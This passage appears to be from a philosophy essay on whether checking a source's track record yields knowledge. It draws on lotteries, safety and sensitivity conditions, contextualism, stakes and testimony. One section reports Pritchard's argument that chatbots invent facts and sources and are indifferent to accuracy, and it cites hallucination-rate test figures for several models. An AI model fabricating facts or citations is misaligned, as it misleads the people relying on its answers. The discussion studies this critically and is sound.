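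Sensitivity also matches what the checks can show about the whole batch. Suppose the verifier believes that at most 97 of the 10,000 answers are wrong. This belief is sensitive, because if 98 had been wrong, she would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding an error and so not forming the belief. Suppose she believes instead that none are wrong. This belief is insensitive even if the source made no mistakes, because if just one answer had been wrong, she would still have had a 97 per cent chance of finding no errors, and she would most probably have believed the same thing.

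However, a source can have an excellent record even if its answers don't depend on the facts. Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, discusses Jonathan Adler's example of a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective. One inspector approves every widget without looking, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. His colleague uses a detector with an error rate of three in 1,000 for both defective and sound widgets. Out of a million widgets, he makes about 1,000 mistakes and she makes about 3,000, but he approves all 1,000 defective widgets while she approves only about three of them.

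If the verifier checked 300 of each inspector's verdicts at random, the inspector who pays no attention to the facts would have a 74 per cent chance of a perfect record, and his colleague would have only a 41 per cent chance. So a track-record test can favour the inattentive source. In the same way, a source that answers "yes" to everything will do very well on a batch in which almost all the correct answers are "yes". The remedy is to include enough cases of the rare kind in the sample. With 20 widgets that the verifier knew to be defective, the inattentive inspector would get every one wrong, and his colleague would have a 94 per cent chance of getting every one right.

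Roush proposes a condition like sensitivity but stated in probabilities. To know that p, a person must be likely to believe p if it is true and unlikely to believe it if it is false. The first inspector has a 100 per cent chance of believing that a defective widget is fine, and his colleague has a 0.3 per cent chance.

The factory isn't a perfect match for the lottery, though, because the probabilities are not equal. About three in a million of the widgets the second inspector approves are defective, compared with one in a thousand of those the first inspector approves. Someone who cared only about probability could also prefer the second inspector's approvals.

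Her rejections show that sensitivity isn't enough for knowledge. She rejects about 3,994 widgets in a million, and only 997 of those are defective. When she correctly believes that a rejected widget is defective, her belief is sensitive, because the detector would almost certainly have passed a good one. But the belief was only 25 per cent likely to be true, so the verifier needs the high probability as well.

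### Accurate for the wrong reasons

Even a source that responds to each case can respond to the wrong feature of it. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a computer program to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays, an example he adapts from a study by DeGrave and colleagues. The images of infected patients come from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another, and the two collections differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders. The program learns to use this difference and does extremely well on test images from the same collections.

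A random check would not expose the problem. If all 10,000 images came from those two collections, the program could easily pass 300 checks, and its next diagnosis would very probably be right. But Vandenburgh thinks a doctor who believed the diagnosis would not know that the patient had Covid. A healthy patient could easily have stood in the same position, and the program would have reported Covid for him too. The belief is unsafe, much like a true belief that the Blue Bus Company caused an accident, when the belief is based on the company's owning most of the buses.

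It is harder to say whether the belief is sensitive, because it isn't obvious what would have happened if the patient had been healthy. If his x-ray would still have had the same space above the shoulders, the program would still have reported Covid, so the doctor's belief is not sensitive. If his x-ray would have come from the other collection, the program would have reported no infection, so the belief is sensitive.

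Enoch and Spectre find the same difficulty in criminal trials. If the defendant had not committed a rare crime, there might have been no crime and no trial. They suggest keeping everything else fixed, including the trial, and changing only the defendant's guilt. Doing the same with the x-ray gives the result Vandenburgh wants. But as Enoch and Spectre admit, the definition of sensitivity doesn't determine what to keep fixed, and safety has a parallel problem.

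Using an irrelevant feature is not always a fault. Vandenburgh imagines a program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes x + 0.3xy, where y is also 0 or 1, and reports that x is 1 if the result is above 0.5. Changing y can change the result but never the answer, which is always right. So a doctor who finds that a program uses the space above the shoulders has reason to be suspicious, but she still has to find out whether using that space could make a diagnosis wrong.

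Whether a correct diagnosis is safe also depends on where the program is used. Suppose another program detects Covid from the lungs but mistakes SARS for it. Its correct diagnoses may be safe in a hospital without SARS patients. Vandenburgh says they are unsafe in a hospital with many, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. A doctor who moved from the first hospital to the second could therefore lose the ability to learn from the program, even though neither the program nor her way of using it had changed.

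### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard applies the safety condition to generative AI, meaning programs, such as chatbots, that produce text or images. He grants that their answers are reliable in the sense that they are highly likely to be accurate, but he denies that anyone can gain knowledge just by trusting them.

He explains the difference between reliability and safety with a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. It is reliable but unsafe. He says skydivers carry a second parachute because two could not easily both fail. But a second parachute also makes total failure less probable. If each failed independently once in 100 jumps, both would fail only once in 10,000. A skydiver who cared only about probability would also want a second parachute, so the example doesn't show that safety matters separately.

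Pritchard's empirical premise is that generative AI could easily give false answers even where it gives true ones. He points out that chatbots invent facts and sources, and usually withdraw them as soon as a user objects. He takes this to show what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". Pritchard thinks a chatbot is neither trying to get the answer right, as a mistaken expert is, nor trying to mislead, as a liar is. It gives accurate answers by default because it has learned to imitate people who know things, but nothing in the way it works makes accuracy essential to a good answer.

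Test results suggest that the tendency to make things up varies a great deal between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. One measure is the "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for its GPT-6.2 Sol. A Chinese news article, Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), reports much lower rates for Google's models, with 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

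These rates measure the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 per cent of the questions correctly. The one with a hallucination rate of 59 per cent answers about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly, so about 28 per cent of its answers are wrong. The one with a rate of 4 per cent answers 1.6 per cent of the questions wrongly, so about 2.6 per cent of its answers are wrong. The rates also exclude lucky guesses, since the test counts those as correct answers.

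The figures fit Pritchard's premise well for a model that guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but less well for one that nearly always declines to answer them. It seems misleading to call the latter indifferent to accuracy, whatever causes it to decline. Pritchard also allows that developers may one day make AI safe enough to trust. The rates range from 4 to 59 per cent, which is a reason to judge each model separately.

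Even a high error rate doesn't settle whether a particular answer is safe. A model that invents details of obscure treaties may still name the capital of France correctly every time someone asks, in which case it could not easily have been wrong on that question. Pritchard's conclusion follows only if believing the model about Paris and believing it about treaties count as the same way of forming a belief.

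Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI together with independent support. If the verifier looked up answer 301 in a good reference book, she would clearly have such support. It is less clear that her 300 checks provide it, because they mainly show that the source is reliable, which Pritchard grants from the start. If the source is as he describes, no number of checks on other answers would let her know answer 301 merely by trusting the source.

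### What sensitivity rules out

Sensitivity explains the lottery cases, but it also seems to exclude beliefs that people know to be true. In Sosa's best-known example, a woman drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her apartment building and soon afterwards believes that it has reached the basement. It has, and she seems to know this. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, she would have had no sign of it and would still have believed it had reached the basement. Her belief is insensitive, and so are many other ordinary beliefs about what people can't see.

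The verifier has a similar problem with closure when she makes a simple deduction. Suppose she believes that the compound dissolves in water and that the source answered that it does. Her belief is sensitive, because if the compound had been insoluble, or if the source had given the other answer, she would most probably have believed something else. She can deduce from it that the source answered question 301 correctly. But her belief in that conclusion is insensitive, because if the source had answered incorrectly, she would still have had her 300 successful checks and would still have thought it was right.

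If knowledge requires sensitivity, she can know that the compound dissolves and that the source said it does, but not that the source answered correctly. That is very hard to accept. Rejecting multi-premise closure, as Hill and Schechter do, doesn't help, because she can deduce that the source answered correctly from a single premise, the conjunction of the first two claims.

Nozick accepted that closure fails. Enoch and Spectre claim only that sensitivity usually matters, not that knowledge always requires it. On their view, the rubbish bag doesn't refute this claim, just as one healthy smoker doesn't refute the claim that smoking causes cancer. That is a fair defence of their work on legal evidence, but it is less useful to someone deciding about answer 301, because she would also have to know whether sensitivity matters in her case.

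They also suggest that whether the woman's belief about the bag is sensitive depends on what we keep fixed. If we don't keep fixed the fact that she dropped the bag, the closest situation in which it isn't in the basement may be one where she never dropped it. In that situation she wouldn't believe it was there, so her belief would be sensitive. But they think every way of deciding what to keep fixed raises its own problems, and they don't expect anyone to find a version of sensitivity that works in every case.

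### Dodd's dilemma for safety

The safety condition was supposed to rule out knowledge for the ticket holder but not for the woman with the rubbish bag. Dodd argues that any safety condition strict enough to explain why the ticket holder doesn't know also leads to scepticism.

Zhao makes the condition precise in two ways, but neither seems to separate the ticket holder from the woman. Strong safety requires a belief to be true in *all* nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way, while weak safety requires this only in *most* of them. The ticket wins in a few nearby worlds, so strong safety rules out knowledge for the ticket holder. But the bag also seems to snag in a few, so strong safety rules out knowledge for the woman as well. Weak safety allows both of them to know.

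Another of Sosa's examples, which Enoch and Spectre discuss, is close to the verifier's case. A company employs a million people to answer questions about its products, and exactly one of them is a liar. A caller reaches an honest operator and believes what she tells him. Surely he can learn something this way. Yet he could have reached the liar as easily as any other particular operator, so strong safety implies that he doesn't know. If the source makes errors at random on one question in 1,000, strong safety similarly implies that the verifier doesn't know answer 301, while weak safety allows that she does.

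Sensitivity handles the case of the operators better. If the claim had been false, an honest operator would most probably still have taken the call, and she would have told the caller that it was false.

Pritchard tries to find a middle way by requiring a belief to be true in all the *very* close worlds and most of the close ones. The ticket would win if just a few balls fell differently, so that possibility is very close. If bags hardly ever snag, many details would have to be different for this one to snag, so that possibility is further away.

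Zhao replies with a lottery in which a machine draws three balls out of 100. Lottie's numbers include 13, and the odds lead her to believe that she will lose. Later, a chemical effect makes ball 13 swell too much to fit through the machine. Now a lot would have to change for her to win, so Pritchard's condition no longer rules out her knowing that she will lose. But Lottie hasn't heard about the ball, so her reasons are the same as before. It would be bizarre if she could now know that she will lose while players without a 13 still could not.

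In *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, Ochoa (2025) takes this further with an imaginary lottery between planets. Each planet picks one digit of the winning number by a vast process that takes nearly 5,000 years, such as waiting for fungus to grow into the shape of a digit. A different result would require enormous changes to the world. Annie's belief that her ticket isn't the winner is therefore safe, but it seems no better a candidate for knowledge than an ordinary ticket holder's. If so, unsafety can't explain why lottery beliefs in general fall short of knowledge.

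Sosa accepts weak safety and says the ticket holder does know. He thinks people deny this because they confuse safety with sensitivity, which the ticket holder's belief lacks. Zhao objects that Sosa has no psychological evidence for this confusion. The confusion should also lead people to deny that the woman knows where her rubbish is, since her belief is also weakly safe and insensitive, yet almost nobody denies it.

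One could also define closeness by probability. Vandenburgh finds it plausible that the nearby worlds include every possibility whose probability is above some threshold, which would explain why SARS matters in one hospital and not in another. But if a one-in-a-million win is below the threshold, the ticket holder's belief that the ticket will lose counts as safe, and if it isn't, many ordinary errors will also count as nearby. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability*, a 2022 article in *Erkenntnis*, concludes that Pritchard's appeal to possible worlds has no advantage over an appeal to probability. In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh agrees that ordinary safety can't always explain why statistical evidence falls short of knowledge, and proposes a causal version instead.

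Safety also needs to be changed to exclude lucky guesses about mathematics. If a source guesses that 97 is prime, the belief counts as safe because 97 is prime in every possible world, so the belief could not have been false. Ochoa distinguishes a "global" version of safety, which requires that the person could not easily have formed *any* false belief in the same way. The guess about 97 fails this requirement because the source could just as easily have guessed that 91 is prime, which is false.

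### When an error would need explaining

Normic support handles the rubbish bag case better than sensitivity does, and it doesn't depend on how close the possibility of a snag is. If the bag gets stuck, something must have caught it, whereas a winning lottery ticket needs no special explanation. The table compares sensitivity, the strong form of safety, and normic support.

| True belief | Usual verdict | Sensitive? | Strongly safe? | Normic support? |
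|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket has lost, from the odds | Not known | No | No | No |
| The ticket has lost, from the newspaper | Known | Yes | Only if a misprint is a distant possibility | Yes |
| The bag is in the basement | Known | No | Only if a snag is a distant possibility | Yes |
| The compound dissolves, from a source that can tell | Disputed | Yes | Only if an error is a distant possibility | Yes, if an error would be abnormal |
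| The compound dissolves, from a lucky guess | Not known | No | No | Yes, if an error would be abnormal |

The last row shows that knowledge requires more than a true belief with normic support. Normic support depends on the verifier's evidence, which is the same whether or not the source guessed. A defender of Smith's view therefore needs some other reason why a lucky guess doesn't give the verifier knowledge, just as everyone needs a reason why a man doesn't know the time when he reads it from a stopped clock that happens to be right.

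The problem of a thousand answers also arises for normic support. If an error in any one answer would be abnormal, it would be more normal for all of them to be right than for any to be wrong. The verifier's evidence then normically supports the claim that all 1,000 are right, even if the probability of that is only 5 per cent.

Enoch and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They agree that mistakes based on good evidence tend to call for explanation, but they find it mysterious what calling for an explanation is. After all, a winning lottery ticket also has an explanation in the movements of the balls.

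This matters for the verifier because sources make errors in different ways. If an error on question 301 would mean that a normally competent chemist had misread the question, the error would need explaining, and the verifier's evidence is like the evidence from a newspaper. If the verifier knows that the source scrambles one answer in 1,000 at random, an error would need no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket. The 300 successful checks and the probability that answer 301 is correct could be the same in both cases.

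## Views that change the standard or the thing known

Whether answer 301 is more like the ticket or the newspaper matters most if there is a single standard for knowing the answer. Some philosophers deny that there is. Others think the verifier knows something slightly different from the answer itself, and a few doubt that knowledge requires truth.

### Contextualism

Contextualists hold that the standard for knowledge depends on who is talking. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, traces explicit versions of the view to Stewart Cohen in 1986, Keith DeRose in 1992 and David Lewis in 1996. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* quotes a formulation by DeRose that describes variation in "the epistemic standards that S must meet" for the sentence "S knows that P" to be true. These standards can vary while S's evidence stays the same.

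Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, proposes that a person knows that p if and only if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, apart from those that the people discussing her are properly ignoring. He compares this use of "every" to that of someone who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, and ignores nearly all the glasses in the world. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if her experiences and memories would be different in it. The verifier could remember the same 300 checks and read the same words on the page even if answer 301 were wrong. So she knows that answer 301 is right only if we may ignore that possibility.

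Lewis gives rules for deciding which possibilities we may ignore. Two favour the verifier, because they let us presume that a sample is representative and that testimony is working as it should, unless something defeats the presumption. Two others can count against her. We may never ignore the actual situation, which is how Lewis ensures that only truths can be known. And if we may not ignore one possibility, we may not ignore another that saliently resembles it.

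On Lewis's account, the rule about resemblance explains why a lottery ticket holder doesn't know that he has lost. Some other ticket has won, and one ticket's winning is much like another's. The rule also explains why nobody learns the time from a stopped clock, and it would rule out knowledge if the source guessed answer 301, since a wrong guess closely resembles a lucky one. If the source answered competently and made no mistakes anywhere, an error on question 301 would have no actual error to resemble. But if 40 of the other answers are wrong, we have to decide whether an error about a medieval treaty saliently resembles an error about whether a compound dissolves, and Lewis offers no way to measure salience.

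Even if the verifier passes all these tests, anyone can make "she knows" false by mentioning a possible error. Lewis calls this the Rule of Attention and considers it almost trivial, because people who are discussing a possibility aren't ignoring it. Suppose a chemist at lunch wonders whether the compound dissolves, and a colleague says of the verifier, "Ask her, she knows." In a seminar that afternoon, somebody points out that the source may have guessed, and a student concludes that the verifier doesn't know. The colleague and the student can both be right, even if the verifier has never thought about guessing, because the truth of each claim depends on which possibilities the speakers are ignoring.

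This has the awkward result that asking whether she can know an answer the source may have guessed makes "no" the correct reply, because the asker has mentioned the guess. Lewis accepts such results. He thinks that examining knowledge, as epistemologists do, destroys it until they return to ordinary life.

People can sometimes undo the effect. If the student raised the possibility of a guess only because he had confused this source with another, everyone may agree to forget it, and soon they really will be ignoring it. But Lewis admits that a determined fallibilist can reject the Rule of Attention and say that what matters is which possibilities we *could* properly have ignored, whether or not somebody has mentioned them. He calls this a standoff. His rule explains why sceptical arguments seem irresistible, and someone who finds them easy to resist doesn't need that explanation.

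The fallibilist's version seems to fit the verifier's case better. If merely mentioning guessing is enough to undermine a claim to know, a source with 300 successful checks is as easy to undermine as one with 300 million. Lewis suggests that whether someone can truly be said to know may not matter much. He says jurors should care more about how strongly to believe in the defendant's guilt and whether to convict. The verifier likewise has to decide whether to use answer 301, and she can't decide that by finding out which conversation she is in.

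### What a mistake would cost

Other philosophers connect knowledge directly with that decision. Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, describe a traveller at a Boston station who is going to see friends in Providence. He asks a stranger whether the train makes all the small stops, such as Foxboro, though he only mildly prefers an express. If the stranger says that it does, it seems fine for him to believe it. If he had to be in Foxboro for a job interview, he would be foolish to board without asking a railway employee.

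Fantl and McGrath propose that a person is justified in believing that p only if it is rational for her to act as if p. Two people with the same evidence can then differ in what they are justified in believing, because one of them has more to lose. If knowledge requires justification, they can also differ in what they know. Stanley (2005) defends a similar view, as does Weatherson (2024), who argues that what people know depends partly on the purposes their beliefs serve.

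This condition gives the verifier a definite limit. After 300 clean checks, and with Laplace's uniform prior, the probability that answer 301 is wrong is 1/302. Suppose that looking it up would cost her $10. If she were certain of the answer, she would never pay to look it up, so acting as if it is correct means using it unchecked. That is rational only if the average loss from doing so is less than $10:

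loss from a wrong answer ÷ 302 < $10

She can therefore know answer 301 if a mistake would cost her less than $3,020, but not if it would cost more. With $1 million at stake, she would need about 100,000 clean checks, which at $10 each would cost about as much as the mistake.

On the stakes-based view, whether the verifier knows depends partly on her own stakes, whereas contextualists look at the situation of the people talking about her. Suppose she needs answer 301 for a pub quiz, and two pharmacists who need it for a prescription are wondering whether she knows it. A contextualist can accept that the pharmacists would be right to say she doesn't. On the stakes-based view, she does know if she meets the other conditions, and the pharmacists are wrong if they deny it, though they may still have good reason not to rely on her.

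The view explains why it seems wrong to say both that she knows the dose of a dangerous drug and that she ought to look it up. But it has strange consequences. Suppose $1,000 is at stake, so she meets the condition. Then someone puts the right reference book on her desk, which cuts the cost of checking to $1 and so lowers the limit to $302. On this view she no longer knows the answer, although she hasn't opened the book and her evidence is no worse. It seems more natural to say she still knows the answer but now has a cheap way to make sure.

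The stakes don't explain the difference between the lottery ticket holder and the newspaper reader either. Their beliefs are equally probable. High stakes may take knowledge away, but the ticket holder doesn't seem to know that he has lost even when nothing depends on it.

### Knowing that an answer is very likely correct

The verifier could claim only that answer 301 is very likely correct, rather than that it is correct. This may be an ordinary claim about her evidence, the claim that her 300 checks and her prior together give the answer a probability of 301/302. She can know that by doing the arithmetic, and it is true even if the answer is wrong.

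Moss (2018) argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that a degree of confidence can itself be knowledge. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains that on this view, believing that it is likely to snow is simply being confident that it will snow, not believing anything about frequencies, evidence or chances. Moss represents the content of such a belief as a set of probability assignments. For "answer 301 is probably correct", the set contains every assignment on which the answer's probability of being correct is above one half, including those on which it is 1.

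Knowledge is still factive, so someone can know that answer 301 is probably correct only if it is probably correct. According to Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, Moss says very little about what makes such a claim true beyond the principle that "Answer 301 is probably correct" is true if and only if answer 301 is probably correct. Anyone who credits the verifier with this knowledge must therefore also think that the answer is probably correct.

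This excludes even some beliefs that are held for good reason. MacFarlane quotes Moss's example of a criminal who has good reason to think that Bond is probably in London, when Bond is not there. Moss says the criminal's belief is false because it is inconsistent with where Bond really is. The table applies this to Ada and Bea, who made the same checks, after which Ada believed a true answer and Bea a false one. It gives the verdicts of someone who has looked up both answers.

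| Claim | Ada's answer 301, which is true | Bea's answer 302, which is false |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | True | False |
| The checks give the answer a probability of 301/302 | True | True |
| The answer is probably correct, in Moss's sense | True | False |
| The answer is exactly 301/302 likely to be correct, in Moss's sense | False | False |

So Bea can't rescue her claim to knowledge by adding "probably" in Moss's sense. She can do so only by talking about her evidence.

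The last row leads to a difficulty that MacFarlane illustrates with a coin. Before he looks at a tossed fair coin, he seems to know that it is 0.5 likely to have landed heads. He also expects to know, once he looks, that this isn't so, because he will know which side is up. But if knowledge is factive, he can't coherently say both. The verifier has the same problem if she claims to know that answer 301 is exactly 301/302 likely to be correct and plans to look it up tomorrow. MacFarlane would solve it by making the truth of such claims relative to the assessor's information, but Moss declines to do this.

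It is also unclear whether 300 checks are enough for this more modest knowledge. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying. Moss thinks the organisers can be justified in being 0.6 confident that Elwood, who was there, climbed it. But they don't know that he is 0.6 likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics. Similarly, the verifier may be unable to rule out that answer 301 is an exception to the source's good record.

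Schimmelpfennig generalises this worry with the case of Thilo, who holds one of 1,000 lottery tickets. If Thilo knows that his ticket has probably lost, he can work out that it hasn't certainly won. But in Moss's system, "it has certainly won" amounts to "it has won", and most philosophers agree that he can't know from the odds alone that it hasn't won. So he doesn't know that it has probably lost either. Moss replies, much as Lewis might, that in most conversations people may ignore the possibility of a win.

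Schimmelpfennig finds this unconvincing, because anyone who understands lotteries is usually aware that a ticket might win. If Thilo may ignore a win when he believes that he has *probably* lost, it is hard to see why he may not also ignore it when he believes that he has lost, in which case he would know both. Schimmelpfennig would instead give a fuller account of what makes probabilistic beliefs true, based on objective chances, such as the chance before the draw that a ticket would lose.

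Even a true and justified belief about what is likely can be right by luck. In Schimmelpfennig's example, Alice reads in an official letter that 999 out of every 1,000 people in a town lottery lose, and concludes that she has probably lost. In fact, 999 out of 1,000 win, and the letter is a lie meant to make winning a pleasant surprise. But angry secretaries reversed the odds for a few draws, including hers. So she has probably lost, as she believes, but she doesn't seem to know it. A verifier could be in a similar position if a coin-tosser answered her 300 test questions correctly and an expert then happened to take over for question 301.

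These problems aside, knowing that an answer is very likely correct is different from knowing that it is correct. The verifier may need only the first kind of knowledge to act. But she believes outright that answer 301 is right, and Moss's theory doesn't imply that the checks turn this belief into knowledge.

### Saying that people "knew" falsehoods

A more radical approach is to question factivity itself. Allan Hazlett starts from ordinary remarks, such as that everyone knew stress caused ulcers, and a line in the film *Titanic* in which a character says of the ship's captain that "everything he knows is wrong". People accept such remarks, and Hazlett thinks the best explanation is that they can be true. On his account, for "S knows that Q" to be true, S must have a reliably formed belief that Q, but Q need not be true.

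He then has to explain why saying that someone knows Q usually seems to imply that Q is true. Suppose one police officer asks another what the FBI has learned about a bomb, and she replies, "They know the bomb was homemade." People expect each other to be helpful, so she would have added that the FBI was wrong if she had thought so. Because she didn't, her reply suggests that the bomb was homemade, although her words don't strictly imply it.

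Turri objects that speakers can usually cancel a suggestion of this kind. Nobody is puzzled if someone says that she drove home in the rush hour but the roads were luckily quiet. By contrast, "They know the bomb was homemade, although it wasn't" sounds awful. He also imagines that the two officers are terrorists who built the bomb in a sophisticated laboratory and planted evidence to fool the FBI, and that each knows the other knows this. If one says, "They know it was homemade," she can't mislead the other, but her claim still seems false. Factivity easily explains why it seems false, while Hazlett's theory doesn't.

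Turri is less convincing when he reinterprets Hazlett's examples. He suggests that the remark about ulcers could mean some people knew that stress caused *some* ulcers, which may well be true. But the point of the remark was that the doctors had overturned an accepted belief. His other suggestion, that the speaker was exaggerating, fits the remark better. Experiments could also test how people judge such sentences.

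Hazlett concludes that epistemologists should stop relying on the ordinary use of "know". Turri replies that they could rely on the phrase "knows it is true" instead, since nobody says that some cultures know it's true that the Earth is flat. If that phrase means the same as "knows", then "knows" is factive after all. If it doesn't, epistemologists can still raise the original question by asking whether the verifier knows it is true that the compound dissolves.

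### Approximate truth

Turri has since become a critic of factivity. Kyle reports that Turri and Wesley Buckwalter now hold that knowledge requires only approximate truth, and that Adam Bricker has proposed something similar under the name "truthlikeness". The idea is attractive for measurements. If a source gives the length of a river as 350 kilometres and it is really 346, someone who believes the source seems to have learned something. A defender of factivity can reply that this person knows the river is *about* 350 kilometres long, which is exactly true. For a question such as whether a compound dissolves, it is hard to see how "yes" could be approximately true if the answer is "no".

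Kyle doesn't discuss these proposals, but points out that anyone who denies that knowledge requires truth must reject a premise of the proof that it does. Supporters of approximate truth would presumably deny that knowing whether something is so requires having the right answer. They would then say that she knows whether the river is 350 kilometres long, although her answer to that question is wrong.

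They could instead allow her to know both that the river is 350 kilometres long and that it isn't. Kyle argues that this would be absurd, because anything follows from a contradiction. If people can know whatever follows from what they know, she could come to know anything, even that she is a boiled carrot. Philosophers who think that people can't always combine the things they know would not be worried by this version of the argument, so Kyle offers several others. One is that knowledge requires belief, and nobody can be sure of something and also sure of its opposite.

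### "Not false" without a proof

Artemov and Protopopescu (2016), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, also reject the formula Kp → p, but they don't allow anyone to know a falsehood. They work in intuitionistic logic, in which a statement is true only if it has a proof and false only if assuming it has one leads to a contradiction. In this logic, "not not p", written ¬¬p, is weaker than p because it means only that nobody could show that p has no proof.

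One intuitionistic view treats knowledge as the result of verification. To know that p is to have verified that p has a proof, which one can do without having the proof. Examples include zero-knowledge protocols, in which somebody convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. Most mathematicians know on good authority that Fermat's Last Theorem is true but couldn't prove it. And someone who finds her bag cut and her wallet gone knows that someone stole it, although an intuitionistic proof of that would have to name the thief.

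In intuitionistic logic, Kp → p would mean that there is a general method for turning any proof that somebody knows p into a proof of p. There is no such method, since a zero-knowledge protocol is designed to keep the proof hidden. Artemov and Protopopescu therefore replace the formula with

Kp → ¬¬p,

which means that if someone knows p, then p can't be false. It follows in two lines that nobody knows a falsehood. Suppose that someone knows p and that p is false. From the first, ¬¬p; from the second, ¬p; and these contradict each other. In ordinary logic, p and ¬¬p are equivalent, so the new formula is just the familiar truth requirement.

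In one of Artemov and Protopopescu's examples, which is close to the verifier's case, a computer program checks a statement by a method with a "cosmologically small" probability of error. They think any reasonable agent would accept the result and would then know the statement without having a proof of it. But the verifier's probability of error is much larger, at 1 in 302. The example is also less informative about luck than it may seem. If the program made a rare mistake and approved a false statement, the user would not know that statement. Artemov and Protopopescu guarantee this by adopting the formula above as an axiom. Without it, their system is a logic of belief, and beliefs can be false, as when Europeans who had seen only white swans thought that all swans were white.

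### Norton's complaint

Norton would drop the truth requirement and count any belief as knowledge if experience supports it strongly enough. In *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, he complains that no method can assure anyone that the truth requirement has been met. In the examples philosophers discuss, an all-knowing narrator announces that the belief is true, but real inquirers have no such narrator. Norton thinks a definition of knowledge should let us say that at least some results of our best science are knowledge. He argues that a definition requiring truth prevents this, because we can never positively affirm that those results are true.

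Norton's premise is right, but it doesn't show that we can't call scientific results knowledge. Strong evidence that the Earth orbits the Sun is equally strong evidence that it is *true* that the Earth orbits the Sun. Astronomers can therefore affirm that they have met the truth requirement as confidently as they affirm anything else. They might be wrong, but Norton doesn't normally think that people must be certain of something to affirm it.

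He also quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who argued that someone who is satisfied with her evidence for a belief learns nothing more by asking whether she knows it. This fairly describes the verifier just after her checks. But people also use "know" when they look back. If Bea looks up answer 302 and finds that it is wrong, she will say that she only thought she knew it. On Norton's definition, she did know it if the checks supported it strongly enough, so she can only say that what she knew was false.

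The definition also seems to give the lottery ticket holder knowledge, since the odds support his belief very strongly. Every other ticket holder, including the winner, would then also know that his ticket had lost. Norton might not mind, because he is willing to give up the word "knowledge" and speak only of well-supported beliefs. But that wouldn't settle whether the verifier has knowledge, since nobody doubts that the verifier's belief is well supported.

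### Whether dropping factivity would help

None of these proposals helps Ada, whose answer is true. If knowledge requires truth and some other conditions, then whether she knows answer 301 depends only on the other conditions, and dropping the truth requirement doesn't help her meet them. Requiring only approximate truth doesn't help her either, since an answer that is exactly right is also approximately right.

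Dropping truth as a separate condition on knowledge could give knowledge only to Bea, and it might not do even that. Her belief is false, and a false belief is neither safe nor sensitive, so if knowledge requires safety or sensitivity, she still lacks it. A view that counts her as knowing would have to weaken those conditions too.

On Norton's definition, Ada could know answer 301 even if the source had guessed it, because he drops the condition against luck as well as the truth requirement. He considers the stopped clock harmless because the man who looked at it ended up with the right time, which is better than having good evidence for the wrong one. Someone who agreed with him about luck but kept the truth requirement could say that Ada knows a lucky guess, but not that Bea knows her false answer. Dropping only the truth requirement would leave a guess as much of an obstacle for Ada as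 before.

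## Sources that sometimes guess

Suppose the source guessed answer 301 and happened to be right. Hardly anyone thinks the verifier then knows the answer, but explaining why is surprisingly hard. The simplest explanation is that the source didn't know the answer either, so it had no knowledge to pass on.

### The transmission principle

This explanation relies on what philosophers call the transmission principle:

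*A hearer can learn that p from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows that p.*

Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare relying on a speaker who doesn't know to relying on a friend to pay your bar bill when neither of you has any money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main reasons for thinking that speakers can't pass on knowledge they lack is an analogy with memory. People can't know something just by remembering it if they didn't know it before, and testimony seems to carry knowledge between people much as memory carries it through time.

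If the principle applies to the verifier, it settles the case of the lucky guess. But it may not apply to her, because some of its defenders, including Robert Audi, restrict it to hearers who take the speaker's word. People can also treat a speaker's words as a sign, as they might predict the weather from the behaviour of animals. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, borrows an example from Sanford Goldberg. Susan knows that her patient Phillip is in a good mood when and only when it's sunny. He arrives in a good mood and says that it's sunny, and she believes this because of his mood. She would learn that it was sunny even if Phillip had no idea.

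The verifier seems to be doing something similar. She believes answer 301 because she has learned from 300 checks that the source's answers tend to match the facts. If the source is an instrument, it may have no beliefs, but people can still learn the temperature from a thermometer. So the source's lack of knowledge can't be the whole reason she doesn't know that an answer is true when it is a lucky guess.

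### Speakers who teach what they don't know

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that the principle is false even for hearers who take a speaker's word. Her best-known example is a creationist who has to teach evolution at a Catholic elementary school. The teacher studies reliable books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They seem to learn this from her, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it.

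One reply is that the biologists who wrote her books did know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a weaker principle that requires only the first speaker in the chain to know. Graham answers this with a creationist teacher who finds a fossil on a school trip. The fossil proves that ancient humans once lived in the area, which nobody knew before, and she tells her pupils this without believing it herself. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, replace her with first-rate scientists whose religion keeps them from believing their own discovery.

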